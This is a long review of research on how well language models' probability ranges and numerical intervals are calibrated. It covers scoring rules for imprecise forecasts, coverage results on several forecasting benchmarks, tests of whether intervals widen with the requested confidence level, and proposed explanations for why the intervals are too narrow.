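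*Scoring imprecise credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) generalizes the impossibility result, and its proof helps explain it. A range has two bounds, so the possible ranges fill a two-dimensional area, while the possible penalties lie on a line. Strict rewards require every range to have a different penalty if the event happens. If two ranges had the same penalty in that case, they could differ only when the event doesn't happen, so one would be at least as good as the other either way. But no continuous rule can assign a different point on a line to every point in an area. Allowing infinite penalties does not help, and a score that met the other conditions would have to jump almost everywhere.

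Quantity intervals also have two bounds, but they don't have this problem because a quantity can take many values. Two intervals can score the same for one true value and differently for others, with each better in some cases. An event has only two outcomes, so two probability ranges that tie on one outcome can't each be better in some other case.

### Three ways to respond

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would drop the demand for strict rewards. They hold that a rational person must rate their own belief among the best for accuracy, but need not rate it the single best. Many scores meet this weaker condition, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also prove that, under some plausible assumptions, every such score is equivalent to scoring a single point within the range, such as its midpoint. The range 0 to 1 and the single probability 0.5 could then get the same penalty whatever the outcome.

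They accept that a score based on the midpoint is useless to an experimenter who wants people to reveal how wide their ranges are. They don't think this counts against imprecise beliefs, because the width reflects the quality of the evidence, not accuracy. They compare a historian who knows that US president Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with someone who assumes that every 19th-century president did. Both are equally accurate about Arthur's whiskers, but the historian has much better evidence. This is a reasonable defence of ranges as descriptions of evidence, but it also means that a researcher can't use accuracy alone to check whether a model's widths are honest.

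In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) keep the goal of strict rewards but change the scoring. They attribute the impossibility to indecision. A forecaster who believes the probability is between 0.4 and 0.7 has no single expected penalty for a report, because each probability in that range implies a different one. One report may be better if the probability is 0.4 and another if it is 0.7, so the forecaster needs a rule for weighing the probabilities against each other. Singh and colleagues propose that the person who will use the forecast should supply this rule.

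To get an honest range, the user should announce only a probability distribution over possible weightings of the two bounds, then draw one at random after seeing the report. If the user announced a fixed rule, such as acting on the average of the bounds, the forecaster could report that average instead of the range and lose nothing. If every weighting has a chance of being drawn, and each probability has its own best action, the forecaster does best only by reporting an honest range.

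For example, suppose the user picks a point at random between the reported bounds and applies the Brier score to it. The forecaster, who believes the probability is between 0.4 and 0.7, picks the corresponding point in their own range and uses it as the event's probability when calculating the expected penalty. Averaged over the possible draws, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an honest report, slightly lower than the 0.2475 for reporting only 0.55.

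But the advantage exists only for a forecaster who uses the user's random draw to settle their own doubts. It does not appear in the penalties the forecaster receives. Averaged over draws, the penalty for the range 0.4 to 0.7 is 0.21 if the event happens and 0.31 if it doesn't, while the penalties for 0.55 are about 0.20 and 0.30. A benchmark that averaged these penalties would favour the single number, as the impossibility result implies. To use the method on language models, researchers would need a reason to think that a model resolves its uncertainty in the required way. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

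The three researchers who proved the original impossibility result have since worked on a different approach. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, keeps an ordinary strictly proper score for single probabilities and considers which single forecasts a person would find acceptable. If the person accepts any forecast that is optimal for at least one of the probabilities they take seriously, the acceptable forecasts match those probabilities exactly. Someone who takes seriously every probability from 0.4 to 0.7 would accept 0.4, 0.55 or 0.7, but not 0.8.

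This gives a range a clear meaning based on the forecasts a person would be willing to submit. It resembles Yang and colleagues' request for the smallest plausible and largest defensible probability. However, the reported range depends on the person's decision rule as well as their beliefs. Under the Brier score, someone whose beliefs ran from 0.4 to 0.7 would accept only 0.5 if they wanted to minimize their worst expected penalty. The method also doesn't penalize someone who misreports which forecasts they find acceptable.

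### What researchers can still measure

Without a strictly proper score, researchers can still check whether observed frequencies fall inside a model's probability ranges and whether wider ranges go with more errors.

For the frequency check, a researcher collects the statements to which a model gave roughly the same range, say 0.4 to 0.7, and counts how many are true. This grouping prevents the cancellation described above. The groups need to be fairly large, because chance alone can push a frequency outside the range. If each of 25 statements has a 0.7 probability of being true, there is about a 50% chance that more than 70% of them are true. The researcher also has to report the average width alongside the result, so that a model can't look good by answering 0 to 1.

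Whether a wide range looks justified can depend on how the researcher groups the events. Suppose a hundred coins have unknown biases spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.95. One toss of each will give about 50 heads, so a forecast of 0.5 for every coin will match the overall result. But if a single coin with a 0.8 chance of heads is tossed a hundred times, about 80 tosses will land heads, which is far from 0.5 but within the range 0.05 to 0.95. Wide ranges are useful when the same missing knowledge affects many events. A researcher might therefore group a model's answers by topic as well as by range, since ignorance about one obscure subject could push many of the model's probabilities in the same direction.

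A researcher can test whether wider ranges signal errors by repeatedly pairing a random wrong answer with a random right one and counting how often the wrong answer has the wider range. A score of 100% means the widths rank errors perfectly, and 50% is no better than chance. This measure ignores the scale of the widths. A model that gave ranges 0.01 wide to its right answers and 0.02 wide to its wrong ones would score 100%, although both ranges might be far too narrow.

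Single probabilities can also rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, since answers rated 0.55 should be wrong more often than answers rated 0.95. Ranking answers by the width of their ranges automatically gives a partly similar order, because a range centred on 0.95 can't be more than 0.1 wide, while one centred on 0.55 can be up to 0.9 wide. To find out whether the width adds information, a researcher has to compare answers whose ranges have similar midpoints.

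## How often do models' intervals contain the truth?

Models' intervals usually contain the truth less often than their stated confidence level implies. In a test of 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions, the share of 90% intervals that contained the truth (their coverage) ranged from 61.5% to 79.1%. In another test, on population statistics, coverage of 95% intervals was as low as 9%. Coverage depends on the questions as well as the model. Most of the figures come from models that their developers have since replaced.

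### Trained intervals

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced IntervalQA, a set of tens of thousands of questions with numerical answers, taken from trivia, school mathematics and similar sources. The researchers trained four sizes of DeBERTa-v3, a model that processes text but doesn't generate replies, to output a best estimate and ten intervals, with nominal levels from 50% to 95%. The program built each interval by adding to the previous one, so a 95% interval always contained the 90% interval for the same question.

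The training aimed at correct coverage. When the intervals at some level contained too few true answers, the program moved the bounds towards the answers they had missed. When they contained too many, it penalized width. Even so, the typical gap between coverage and nominal level was 19.1 percentage points for the smallest model and 13.5 for the largest. These figures give only the size of the gap, so they don't show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide. The median interval width was 2,072 for the smallest model and 305 for the largest.

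### Order-of-magnitude questions

By 2025, researchers could ask a model for an interval directly. Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions that call for a rough calculation, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. Every answer is a power of ten. They used 500 questions for testing and another 500 for fitting corrections. The main results are for three small, inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast.

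On average, these models' 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. With 500 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of about two points, so coverage was nearly the same whichever level the prompt specified. Coverage fell between the 90% and 95% levels, which could not have happened if the model had widened its intervals each time, as DeBERTa-v3 had to.

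The models could use only whole powers of ten as bounds, but this should have raised coverage. Suppose a model gives 10⁶ a 50% probability and 10⁷ a 45% probability. Its narrowest 90% interval has to include both, so it has a 95% chance of containing the answer.

Errors in the answer key may explain some of the misses. The key gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state covers about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres and a penny about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, so the answer should be about 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would be right, but the test would count it as a miss. This one example doesn't show how common such errors are, and they would have to be very common to explain misses on a third of the answers. They matter most at the 99% level, where a well-calibrated model would fall short of the target if 5% of the key were wrong.

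### Forecasts of numbers in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko tested larger models on a more practical task. Their benchmark, QuantSightBench, has 1,000 questions about numbers in the news, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The questions come from articles with resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026, and all 11 models' training data ended before September 2025. Each model answered in three settings: with the question alone, with some background information, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025.

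Some of the questions hardly required a forecast. One sample question was about how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035, which they had set at $300 billion in November 2024. Another was about the confirmed death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash, which officials had put at 260 by July. A model could recall or look up these numbers, so these questions probably raised coverage.

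No model reached 90% coverage. These are some of the results with the search tool, for models from mid-2025 to early 2026:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall, although it could change the order of models with similar results. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. The best models' coverage is well above the roughly 50% typical of people's 90% intervals, but people answered different questions, so this doesn't show that the models are better at the task.

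### Search and reasoning

Background information generally improved coverage and interval scores. The search tool brought further improvement, with the largest gains for models with publicly available weights, such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. Qin and Andriushchenko infer that these models mainly lacked information. GPT-5.1's coverage, however, was lower with the search tool (74.6%) than with background information alone (76.0% to 78.4%).

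Across all the models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions where the model searched for one round to 65% where it searched for five. Qin and Andriushchenko's interpretation, which is probably right, is that models searched more when a question was hard, so the drop doesn't show that searching made the intervals worse. To test the effect of searching, the number of searches for each question would have to be fixed in advance.

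They did vary the amount of reasoning directly, in the setting with background information:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Coverage rose most clearly for Opus 4.5, by about seven points. Its interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74, so the extra coverage more than made up for any extra width. The changes for GPT-5.1 are small enough to be due to chance.

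In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked 11 models, mostly from late 2025, for 95% intervals on 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort setting. Higher effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but had no significant effect on coverage overall. The comparison is imperfect because the models didn't always answer the same questions at each setting. For example, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions at low effort, mostly because it reached its output limit before answering.

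Web search often made the estimates worse in a small follow-up test. It raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The correct answers came from calculations on raw survey data, so a search might have found published figures for a slightly different group or definition. The articles in QuantSightBench were more likely to contain recent values of the number in the question.

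Both studies tested Opus 4.5. Its 95% intervals contained the truth for 42.6% of the population statistics, while its 90% intervals, which should contain the truth less often, did so for between 65% and 73% of the news questions. A coverage figure for a model therefore means little without a description of the questions.

### Different levels, or none

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three gave wider intervals at higher confidence levels, unlike the small models in FermiEval, whose coverage barely changed. But their coverage was still too low at every level, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

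The interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 improved at higher confidence levels, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to fewer misses. This is surprising because the penalty multiplier should rise from 10 at the 80% level to 40 at the 95% level. Even a perfect forecaster with a normal distribution would have an expected score that worsens from 3.5 standard deviations at 80% to 4.1 at 90% and 4.7 at 95%. The improvement would be easier to explain if the same multiplier applied at all three levels. Either way, it isn't good evidence that these models are better at 95% intervals than at 80% ones.

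Leaving the confidence level out of the prompt lowered coverage from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Opus 4.6. The models' interval scores, which Qin and Andriushchenko calculated as if the ranges were 90% intervals, rose from about 7 to about 11. A user who treats a "plausible range" as a 90% interval will therefore be wrong more often than one who asks for a 90% interval.

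### Large numbers

Coverage was much lower when the true value was a large number. Most models had coverage above 80% for true values between 1 and 10, but below 65% for values above 100,000, and several fell below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale.

One reason to be cautious about this result is that the size of a number depends on its units. The silver shortage counts as 117.6 because the question asks for millions of ounces, but in ounces it would be in the group with the largest numbers. The result may therefore partly reflect how models handle long numbers or convert units.

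The other is that sorting questions by their true values can lower coverage in some groups even if the forecasts are perfect. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 90% interval of 50 to 150 for each of 20 similar quantities. Eighteen fall inside, one is 40 and one is 200. Coverage is 90% overall but zero among quantities above 150, because that group contains only quantities that were unexpectedly large. Zou and colleagues' calibration measure has the same problem, since it also groups questions by true value. The effect is probably modest in QuantSightBench, where the groups are very broad and most of the intervals are probably much narrower than the groups. Grouping the questions by the model's own median would avoid it.

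### Are wider intervals a sign of larger errors?

Even if intervals are too narrow overall, their widths could still help readers judge which estimates to trust. Qin and Andriushchenko found that every model's intervals tended to be wider when its estimates were further from the truth, and took this as evidence that models adjust their intervals to the difficulty of a question. They divided both the width and the error by the true value so that questions about large quantities wouldn't dominate the results.

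However, dividing both by the same number can create an association on its own. Suppose a model gives the interval 90 to 110 for every question, so that its width can't carry any information:

| True value | Width ÷ true value | Error of midpoint ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |

The relative width rises with the relative error although the model never changes its answer. A small true value makes both figures large.

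Using the midpoint as the estimate can add to the effect. Suppose the truth is 100. The intervals 50 to 200 and 10 to 1,000 are both centred on it in ratio terms, since the first runs from half the truth to twice the truth and the second from a tenth to ten times. But their midpoints are 125 and 505, so the relative errors are 0.25 and 4.05. The wider interval seems to come with a worse estimate only because its midpoint is closer, in ratio terms, to its upper bound.

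The widths may still be informative, but because of these problems, this comparison can't establish how informative they are. A better test would compare the ratio of the two bounds with the ratio between the model's median and the truth. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt already asks for a median, so they could run this test without collecting new answers.

Forecasts of economics experiments provide cleaner evidence. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), models predicted how much a policy or program had changed an outcome, and gave an interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile of their forecast. Interval widths and effects were both measured in standard deviations of the outcome, so a small true effect could not inflate the width. When the researchers sorted the questions into five groups by interval width, the groups with wider intervals appeared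 to have larger errors.

### Too narrow or in the wrong place

An interval can miss the truth because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. If the truth is 108, the interval 95 to 105 has a reasonable centre but is slightly too narrow. If the truth is 1,000, the interval 50 to 150 is wide but has the wrong order of magnitude.

The health questions in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* are a clear example of misplaced intervals. For one set of percentages from a US health survey, the median of the models' estimates was 18.0%, while the median of the true values was 40.3%. The models did well on rare conditions and much worse on common ones. Widening these intervals equally on both sides would add a lot of useless width below the estimates, because the true values were mostly above them.

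Some of the models' largest errors may come from answering in the wrong units rather than from a lack of knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest coverage among the Claude models at 9.5%, had a median error of about 90% of the true value. If a model wrote 0.4 for 40% when the expected answer was 40, its estimate would be off by 99%, and no sensible interval around 0.4 would contain 40.

QuantSightBench (Qin and Andriushchenko) describes Sonnet 4.5's intervals as wide but still often wrong, based on its moderate coverage and poor interval score. A poor score could also come from narrow intervals that miss by a lot. In the medium-effort test, Sonnet 4.5 had slightly higher coverage than Opus 4.5 (71.4% vs. 69.7%) but a worse score (8.12 vs. 7.05). Sonnet 4.5's intervals must therefore have been wider on average, or its misses more distant. Reporting the average width and average penalty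 separately would show which.

The scores suggest that the intervals have another problem besides being too narrow. Suppose that GPT-5.4's errors followed a normal distribution on the log scale, and that its intervals were all too narrow to the same degree, so that they contained the truth 75% of the time. The penalties would then average about 1.1 times the widths, and its actual score of 7.32 would require an average width of about 3.5. With natural logarithms, that means an upper bound more than 30 times the lower one, and few forecasts of news events should need intervals that wide. More likely, many of the intervals were fairly narrow and a minority missed by a huge factor. A single thousandfold error, such as confusing millions with billions, can add nearly 140 points to the score for a question.

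*CausalDS* (2026) counts the two kinds of miss separately. Its benchmark has AI agents analyse data to estimate the effect of one thing on another and give 95% intervals. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than those in QuantSightBench, gave intervals that contained the true answer 46% of the time. They were generally in about the right place but somewhat too narrow. The 46% is a rough figure because there were few questions, with at most 34 usable intervals per run on the harder of two exams.

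### Results for newer models

Few studies have measured coverage for models from the second half of 2026, and they used quite different tasks. The largest is *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on business data and includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra along with cheaper models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents gave 80% intervals for 4,553 series of forecasts, and only 44.8% of the intervals contained the outcome. This figure combines strong and weak models, so the best ones may have done better. It comes from just 72 tasks, and a single surprising outcome could have caused many of the misses.

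The 80% intervals from a simple forecast that assumed no change contained 21 of 32 outcomes (66%) in months other than December, while the models' intervals contained 44.7% of them. For 96.7% of the series, an agent would have maximized its expected grade by reporting its actual beliefs, so the scoring system did not cause the models' low coverage. On a harder variant, 46 of the agents' 47 intervals contained the truth, but they were so wide that the average grade was only 4.8.

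The economics forecasts had the best coverage. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five models it did so between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and chance could explain the differences from 80%. For GPT-5.1 it did so only 65.3% of the time. Good coverage is therefore possible without any correction, at least when most answers fall within a fairly small range. The economics effects are measured in standard deviations and rarely differ by factors of thousands, whereas the answers in QuantSightBench do.

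It is less clear whether a model that does well on one set of questions will do well on another. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the results of changes at companies, using simulated banks and 33 changes at real organizations. Models with better coverage on the simulated changes tended to have better coverage on the real ones, with a correlation of 0.78, but the two tasks were similar. By contrast, GPT-5.1 had one of the best combinations of coverage and interval score on the news questions, but was the only model whose coverage was clearly too low on the economics experiments.

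## Does the width respond to the level requested and to what the model knows?

At a minimum, a model's 95% interval for a quantity should contain its 60% interval for the same quantity, and its intervals should be wider where it knows less. In the study that looked at this most closely, the widths of two older models' intervals depended somewhat on the subject but hardly at all on the confidence level requested. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models widen their intervals when the prompt asks for more confidence, but not by enough.

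### How much wider a 95% interval should be

If a model's uncertainty about a number follows a normal distribution, its 60% interval extends 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the mean and its 95% interval extends 1.96, so the 95% interval should be about 2.3 times as wide. A model whose 60% interval for a city's population is 900,000 to 1.1 million should give a 95% interval of about 770,000 to 1.23 million.

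The ratio can be larger for lopsided distributions. In the small-business revenue example, the 60% interval is $134,000 to $342,000 and the 95% interval is $72,000 to $636,000, which is 2.7 times as wide.

Checking whether a model's interval at the higher confidence level contains its interval at the lower level requires no answer key, but it is a weak test. A model that widened its intervals by only 1% between the two levels would pass, so a researcher should also measure the ratio of the widths.

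The test is also too easy if the model gives both intervals in one reply, because it can make the second fit the first. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test of this kind. Its author asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the number of members in various groups of birds. No model put its percentiles in the wrong order, but the author doubted that the models really understood percentiles.

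Requesting the intervals in separate sessions makes the test harder, but it also adds random variation between answers, so a 95% interval might fail to contain the 60% interval by chance. A fair test would repeat each request and compare the results with pairs of intervals requested at the same level. If the level had no effect, the 95% interval would be wider than the 60% interval only about half the time.

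### Two older models at five levels

Bahaj and colleagues put 6,926 numerical questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models now several generations old. The questions came from FinQA, which covers company financial reports, two sets of medical exam questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. One question was about the recommended number of doses of an oral typhoid vaccine, which is three. The researchers asked for intervals at five confidence levels, five times each.

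GPT-4o-mini's coverage with the basic prompt barely changed with the level:

| Nominal level | Finance | Medicine | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.0% | 60.4% | 68.9% |
| 70% | 16.1% | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 19.0% | 60.4% | 68.2% |
| 95% | 21.1% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

Coverage should have risen by 35 points from the first row to the last. It rose by four points on finance and not at all on the other subjects. On MMLU it fell by about two points, so for some questions the 60% interval contained the truth and the 95% interval didn't. GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage was just as flat, at about 6% on finance, 48% on medicine and 59% on MMLU. The published prompt includes each finance question but not the company report behind it, which may explain the low coverage on finance.

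Whether these intervals were overprecise depends on the confidence level requested in the prompt. On medicine, GPT-4o-mini's coverage was almost exactly right at the 60% level and 35 points too low at the 95% level. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, its MMLU coverage rose to about 80% at every level, so its 60% intervals were too wide and its 95% intervals were still too narrow. Someone who tested only one level could have concluded that the same model was overprecise, well calibrated or too cautious.

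The prompt may have contributed. It describes the lower bound as a number so low that the truth has only a small chance of being below it, but the published formula for that chance is (100 − c/2)%, where c is the requested confidence level. For a 90% interval, this gives 55% instead of the correct 5%. If the models received this formula, their instructions were contradictory. However, the prompt also told them plainly to be c% sure that the answer fell between the bounds.

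### Did the widths change?

Bahaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the requested confidence level and the width of the interval. With the two main prompts, every correlation was between −0.009 and 0.012. They concluded that the models either didn't understand confidence or couldn't adjust it when instructed.

The conclusion may be right, but this correlation is poor evidence for it, because a few questions with huge answers dominate the calculation. The largest MMLU answer is 9.8 trillion, about half the sum of all 1,606 answers. If the intervals for one such question were so wide that all the others were negligible, even a model that widened every interval by exactly the right amount would get a correlation of only about 0.007.

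Flat coverage is better evidence, because every question counts equally, but it isn't conclusive either. A model that knew some numbers and was wildly wrong about the rest would have flat coverage even if its 95% intervals were twice as wide as its 60% ones.

An appendix to the study gives more direct evidence by reporting relative widths, which are each interval's width divided by its larger bound in absolute value. The interval 90 to 110, for example, has a relative width of 0.18. For GPT-3.5-turbo on finance, the average relative widths at all five levels fell roughly between 0.46 and 0.49. The largest proportional variation was for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU with step-by-step reasoning, where the averages ranged from about 0.225 to 0.30. Even if the requested level caused all of that variation, the increase was only a third, whereas correct widening would have roughly doubled the relative width,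 from 0.225 to about 0.46.

A simpler check would be to divide the width of each model's 95% interval by the width of its 60% interval on the same question and report the median ratio. The researchers asked every question at every level, so they could do this without collecting new answers.

### People also ignore the level

*The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* (Jørgensen, 2014) found much the same in people. Jørgensen paid 62 software developers to estimate the work needed to build a system that recommends running shoes. He asked half of them for a range they were 98% confident in and the other half for an 80% range. The prompt explained the levels as frequencies, such as 98 out of 100 similar situations.

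The median interval width was 0.44 times the developer's best estimate in the 98% group and 0.40 times in the 80% group. Chance could explain this difference. For a normal distribution, the 98% intervals should have been 1.8 times as wide as the 80% intervals. Jørgensen expected a ratio of about 2.5, based on the errors in past estimates for 42 software projects and 443 smaller tasks.

He argues that such intervals are too narrow because people ignore the requested level, not because they are overconfident. Developers have no method for telling whether they are 98% or 80% sure, so they choose a minimum and a maximum on other grounds. GPT-4o-mini's results on medicine and MMLU fit this account quite well, since a model that gave the same reasonable-looking range at every level would have the same flat coverage. The account fits newer models less well because their interval widths change with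 the level.

### Do intervals widen where the model knows less?

The relative widths in Bahaj and colleagues' appendix varied more between subjects than between requested confidence levels. GPT-4o-mini's averages with the basic prompt were roughly 0.6 on finance, 0.45 on medicine and 0.35 on MMLU, so its intervals were widest on finance, where its coverage was lowest. The researchers took this as a sign that models have some awareness of how hard a task is, even if they can't follow an instruction about confidence.

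The extra width was far too small, since coverage on finance was still only 18%. It might also reflect the kinds of numbers involved rather than the model's knowledge. Finance answers can be negative, and an interval that spans zero has a very high relative width (2 for the interval −10 to 10). Small whole numbers also raise relative width. An interval of 2 to 4 doses has a relative width of 0.5, even though it extends only one dose either side of the right answer.

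Comparing questions within one subject avoids some of these problems. In *OpenEstimate*, width reliably predicted errors only on health questions. Intervals can also widen without clearly improving coverage, as they did in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* when reasoning effort increased.

Another approach is to make a question more specific and see whether the interval widens. A model can probably estimate the average weight of US adults quite precisely. Its interval should be wider for adults with diabetes, and wider still for those who also have a certain level of mercury in their blood. The questions in *OpenEstimate* would suit this test.

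A more specific question can be easier to answer. For example, the height of Mount Everest is much better known than the average height of mountains in Nepal. The conditions added in this test should therefore narrow the group without picking out a famous case. Interval widths should also be measured relative to the estimate, since a city's population can have a narrower interval than its metropolitan area's just because the city is smaller.

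The bird questions in *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know* varied the certainty of the subject in a different way, by covering both groups with a settled classification and groups that experts were still revising, such as the hawk genus *Accipiter*. Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated on the settled groups, and Opus 4.8 hedged better on the disputed ones. This is weak evidence about either model, because each answered only 54 questions. Telling the two models apart would take more than 3,000 questions, by the paper's estimate.

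### Hints that gave away the answer

Bahaj and colleagues also tried to test the models' confidence by adding a misleading hint to the prompt. The hint included an interval, a source for it, such as "I vaguely remember" or a textbook, and a warning that it might not be true. If a model could already answer correctly, a wrong hint should not have changed its answer.

But the researchers generated the hints around the correct answer, so many of them helped. On finance, GPT-4o-mini's coverage with the basic prompt rose from 18% to 45–50%, depending on the wording, and GPT-3.5-turbo's rose from 6% to 36–38%. On MMLU, the hints made little difference or slightly reduced coverage.

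This could mean that models rely on hints more when they know less, as they should. But finance also had the most room for improvement, so the result would look similar even if the models had followed the hints equally often in every subject. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest placing hints as far as possible from the correct answer. How authoritative the source seemed had no consistent effect. On finance, the textbook hint produced the highest coverage of the three for GPT-3.5-turbo and the lowest for GPT-4o-mini.

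### Merging intervals and asking the model to improve them

Since the researchers had several intervals for each question, they tested whether combining them would help. They tried averaging the bounds, and also taking the *union*, which runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o-mini its earlier intervals, described as answers from a group of people, and asked it to choose the most likely one and propose a better one. These are GPT-4o-mini's average coverage figures:

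| Interval | Finance | Medicine | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 18.3% | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Average of three at the same level | 18.7% | 56.5% | 65.2% |
| Union of three at the same level | 33.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| Union of nine at mixed levels | 55.0% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Model's choice from three | 18.1% | 60.6% | 67.5% |
| Model's new proposal | 14.9% | 51.0% | 58.9% |

Averaging can lower coverage because one bad interval can pull the average away from the truth. If the truth is 3 and the model answers 2 to 4, 2 to 4 and 20 to 30, two of the three intervals are right, but their average is 8 to 12.7. Giving narrower intervals more weight lowered coverage further, to 47% on MMLU.

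The union always has at least as much coverage as any interval in it. Bahaj and colleagues didn't report how wide the unions were, so it is unclear whether the extra coverage was worth the extra width.

The unions do show that the intervals failed to nest. If every lower-level interval fell inside a fixed 95% interval, the union would be no wider than that interval, and its coverage on finance would be at most about 21%, but it was 55%. Sampling variation explains part of the gap, because the union of just three runs at the 95% level had 36% coverage. The model's intervals moved from run to run, and the width of a single interval didn't reflect this.

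Asking the model to review its intervals didn't help. The intervals it chose were about as good as a single reply, and the new ones it proposed had lower coverage in all three subjects. In other studies, by contrast, people improved after seeing other people's answers. One possible reason is that the prompt encouraged narrow intervals by asking for the most likely answer.

### Consistency across related questions

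A researcher can also supply the ranges and ask for their probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. They asked about 14 ranges and combinations of ranges, each in a separate session, for 100 stock-date pairs.

In one particularly inconsistent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 for 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for −1 to 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is too high by about 0.033. Changing each of the three by about 0.011 would make them consistent.

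The researchers' measure of inconsistency generalizes this calculation. It is the smallest limit on how far each probability may move that still allows all 14 to be made consistent. It also equals the profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. The average inconsistency was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for only 0.00005. Models with more consistent probabilities also tended to be more accurate, but consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly consistent.

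Questions linking two stocks or several days made the probabilities less consistent. But GPT-OSS-120B's low score on the simpler questions suggests a way around the nesting problem. If a model's probabilities for a set of ranges are consistent, a program can calculate intervals from them at any level, and the 95% interval will always contain the 60% one. This resembles the bins that reduced overprecision in people. Andrews and Sarkar didn't measure the coverage of such intervals, so their results don't show whether the widths would be right.

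The bird questions allow a similar check on intervals. A family includes every member of each genus in it, so each percentile for the family's size should be at least as high as the same percentile for the genus's size. The weaker models gave some inconsistent sizes.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) says that models usually give inconsistent answers when they answer related questions separately, because nothing makes the answers agree. An inconsistency shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. If a model's 95% interval is narrower than its 60% interval, swapping them would restore the right order, but both could still be far too narrow. For single probabilities, the paper warns that mechanical corrections can improve one forecast but make another worse, and recommends using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast to decide what to change.

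## Why are the intervals too narrow, and can they be corrected?

Nobody has established why models give intervals that are too narrow. Several explanations come from research on people, and one, the "perception tunnel", makes numerical predictions for models. Researchers can still correct coverage by widening a model's intervals according to its past errors, but the corrected intervals can be too wide to be very useful.

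### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model uses only part of what it has learned each time it answers. In their theory, all of the model's knowledge about a quantity would support some probability distribution, but the model bases each reply on one continuous slice of it, as if that slice were the whole distribution. The slice contains a fixed share of the probability, β, and starts at a random point, so one reply may ignore the highest values and the next may ignore the lowest.

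Let I be the probability that lies below the slice, and α one minus the nominal level. Then, in terms of the full distribution:

- probability below the lower bound = I + β × α/2
- probability below the upper bound = I + β × (1 − α/2)
- probability between the bounds = β × (1 − α)

If the full distribution is accurate, coverage is therefore β times the nominal level, and it can never exceed β. A value of 0.65 gives the best fit to GPT-4o-mini's coverage on FermiEval, their set of order-of-magnitude questions:

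| Nominal level | Predicted coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The fit is reasonable, given the sampling error. But a constant coverage of 62% would fit slightly better, so these results don't show that coverage rises with the level as the theory predicts.

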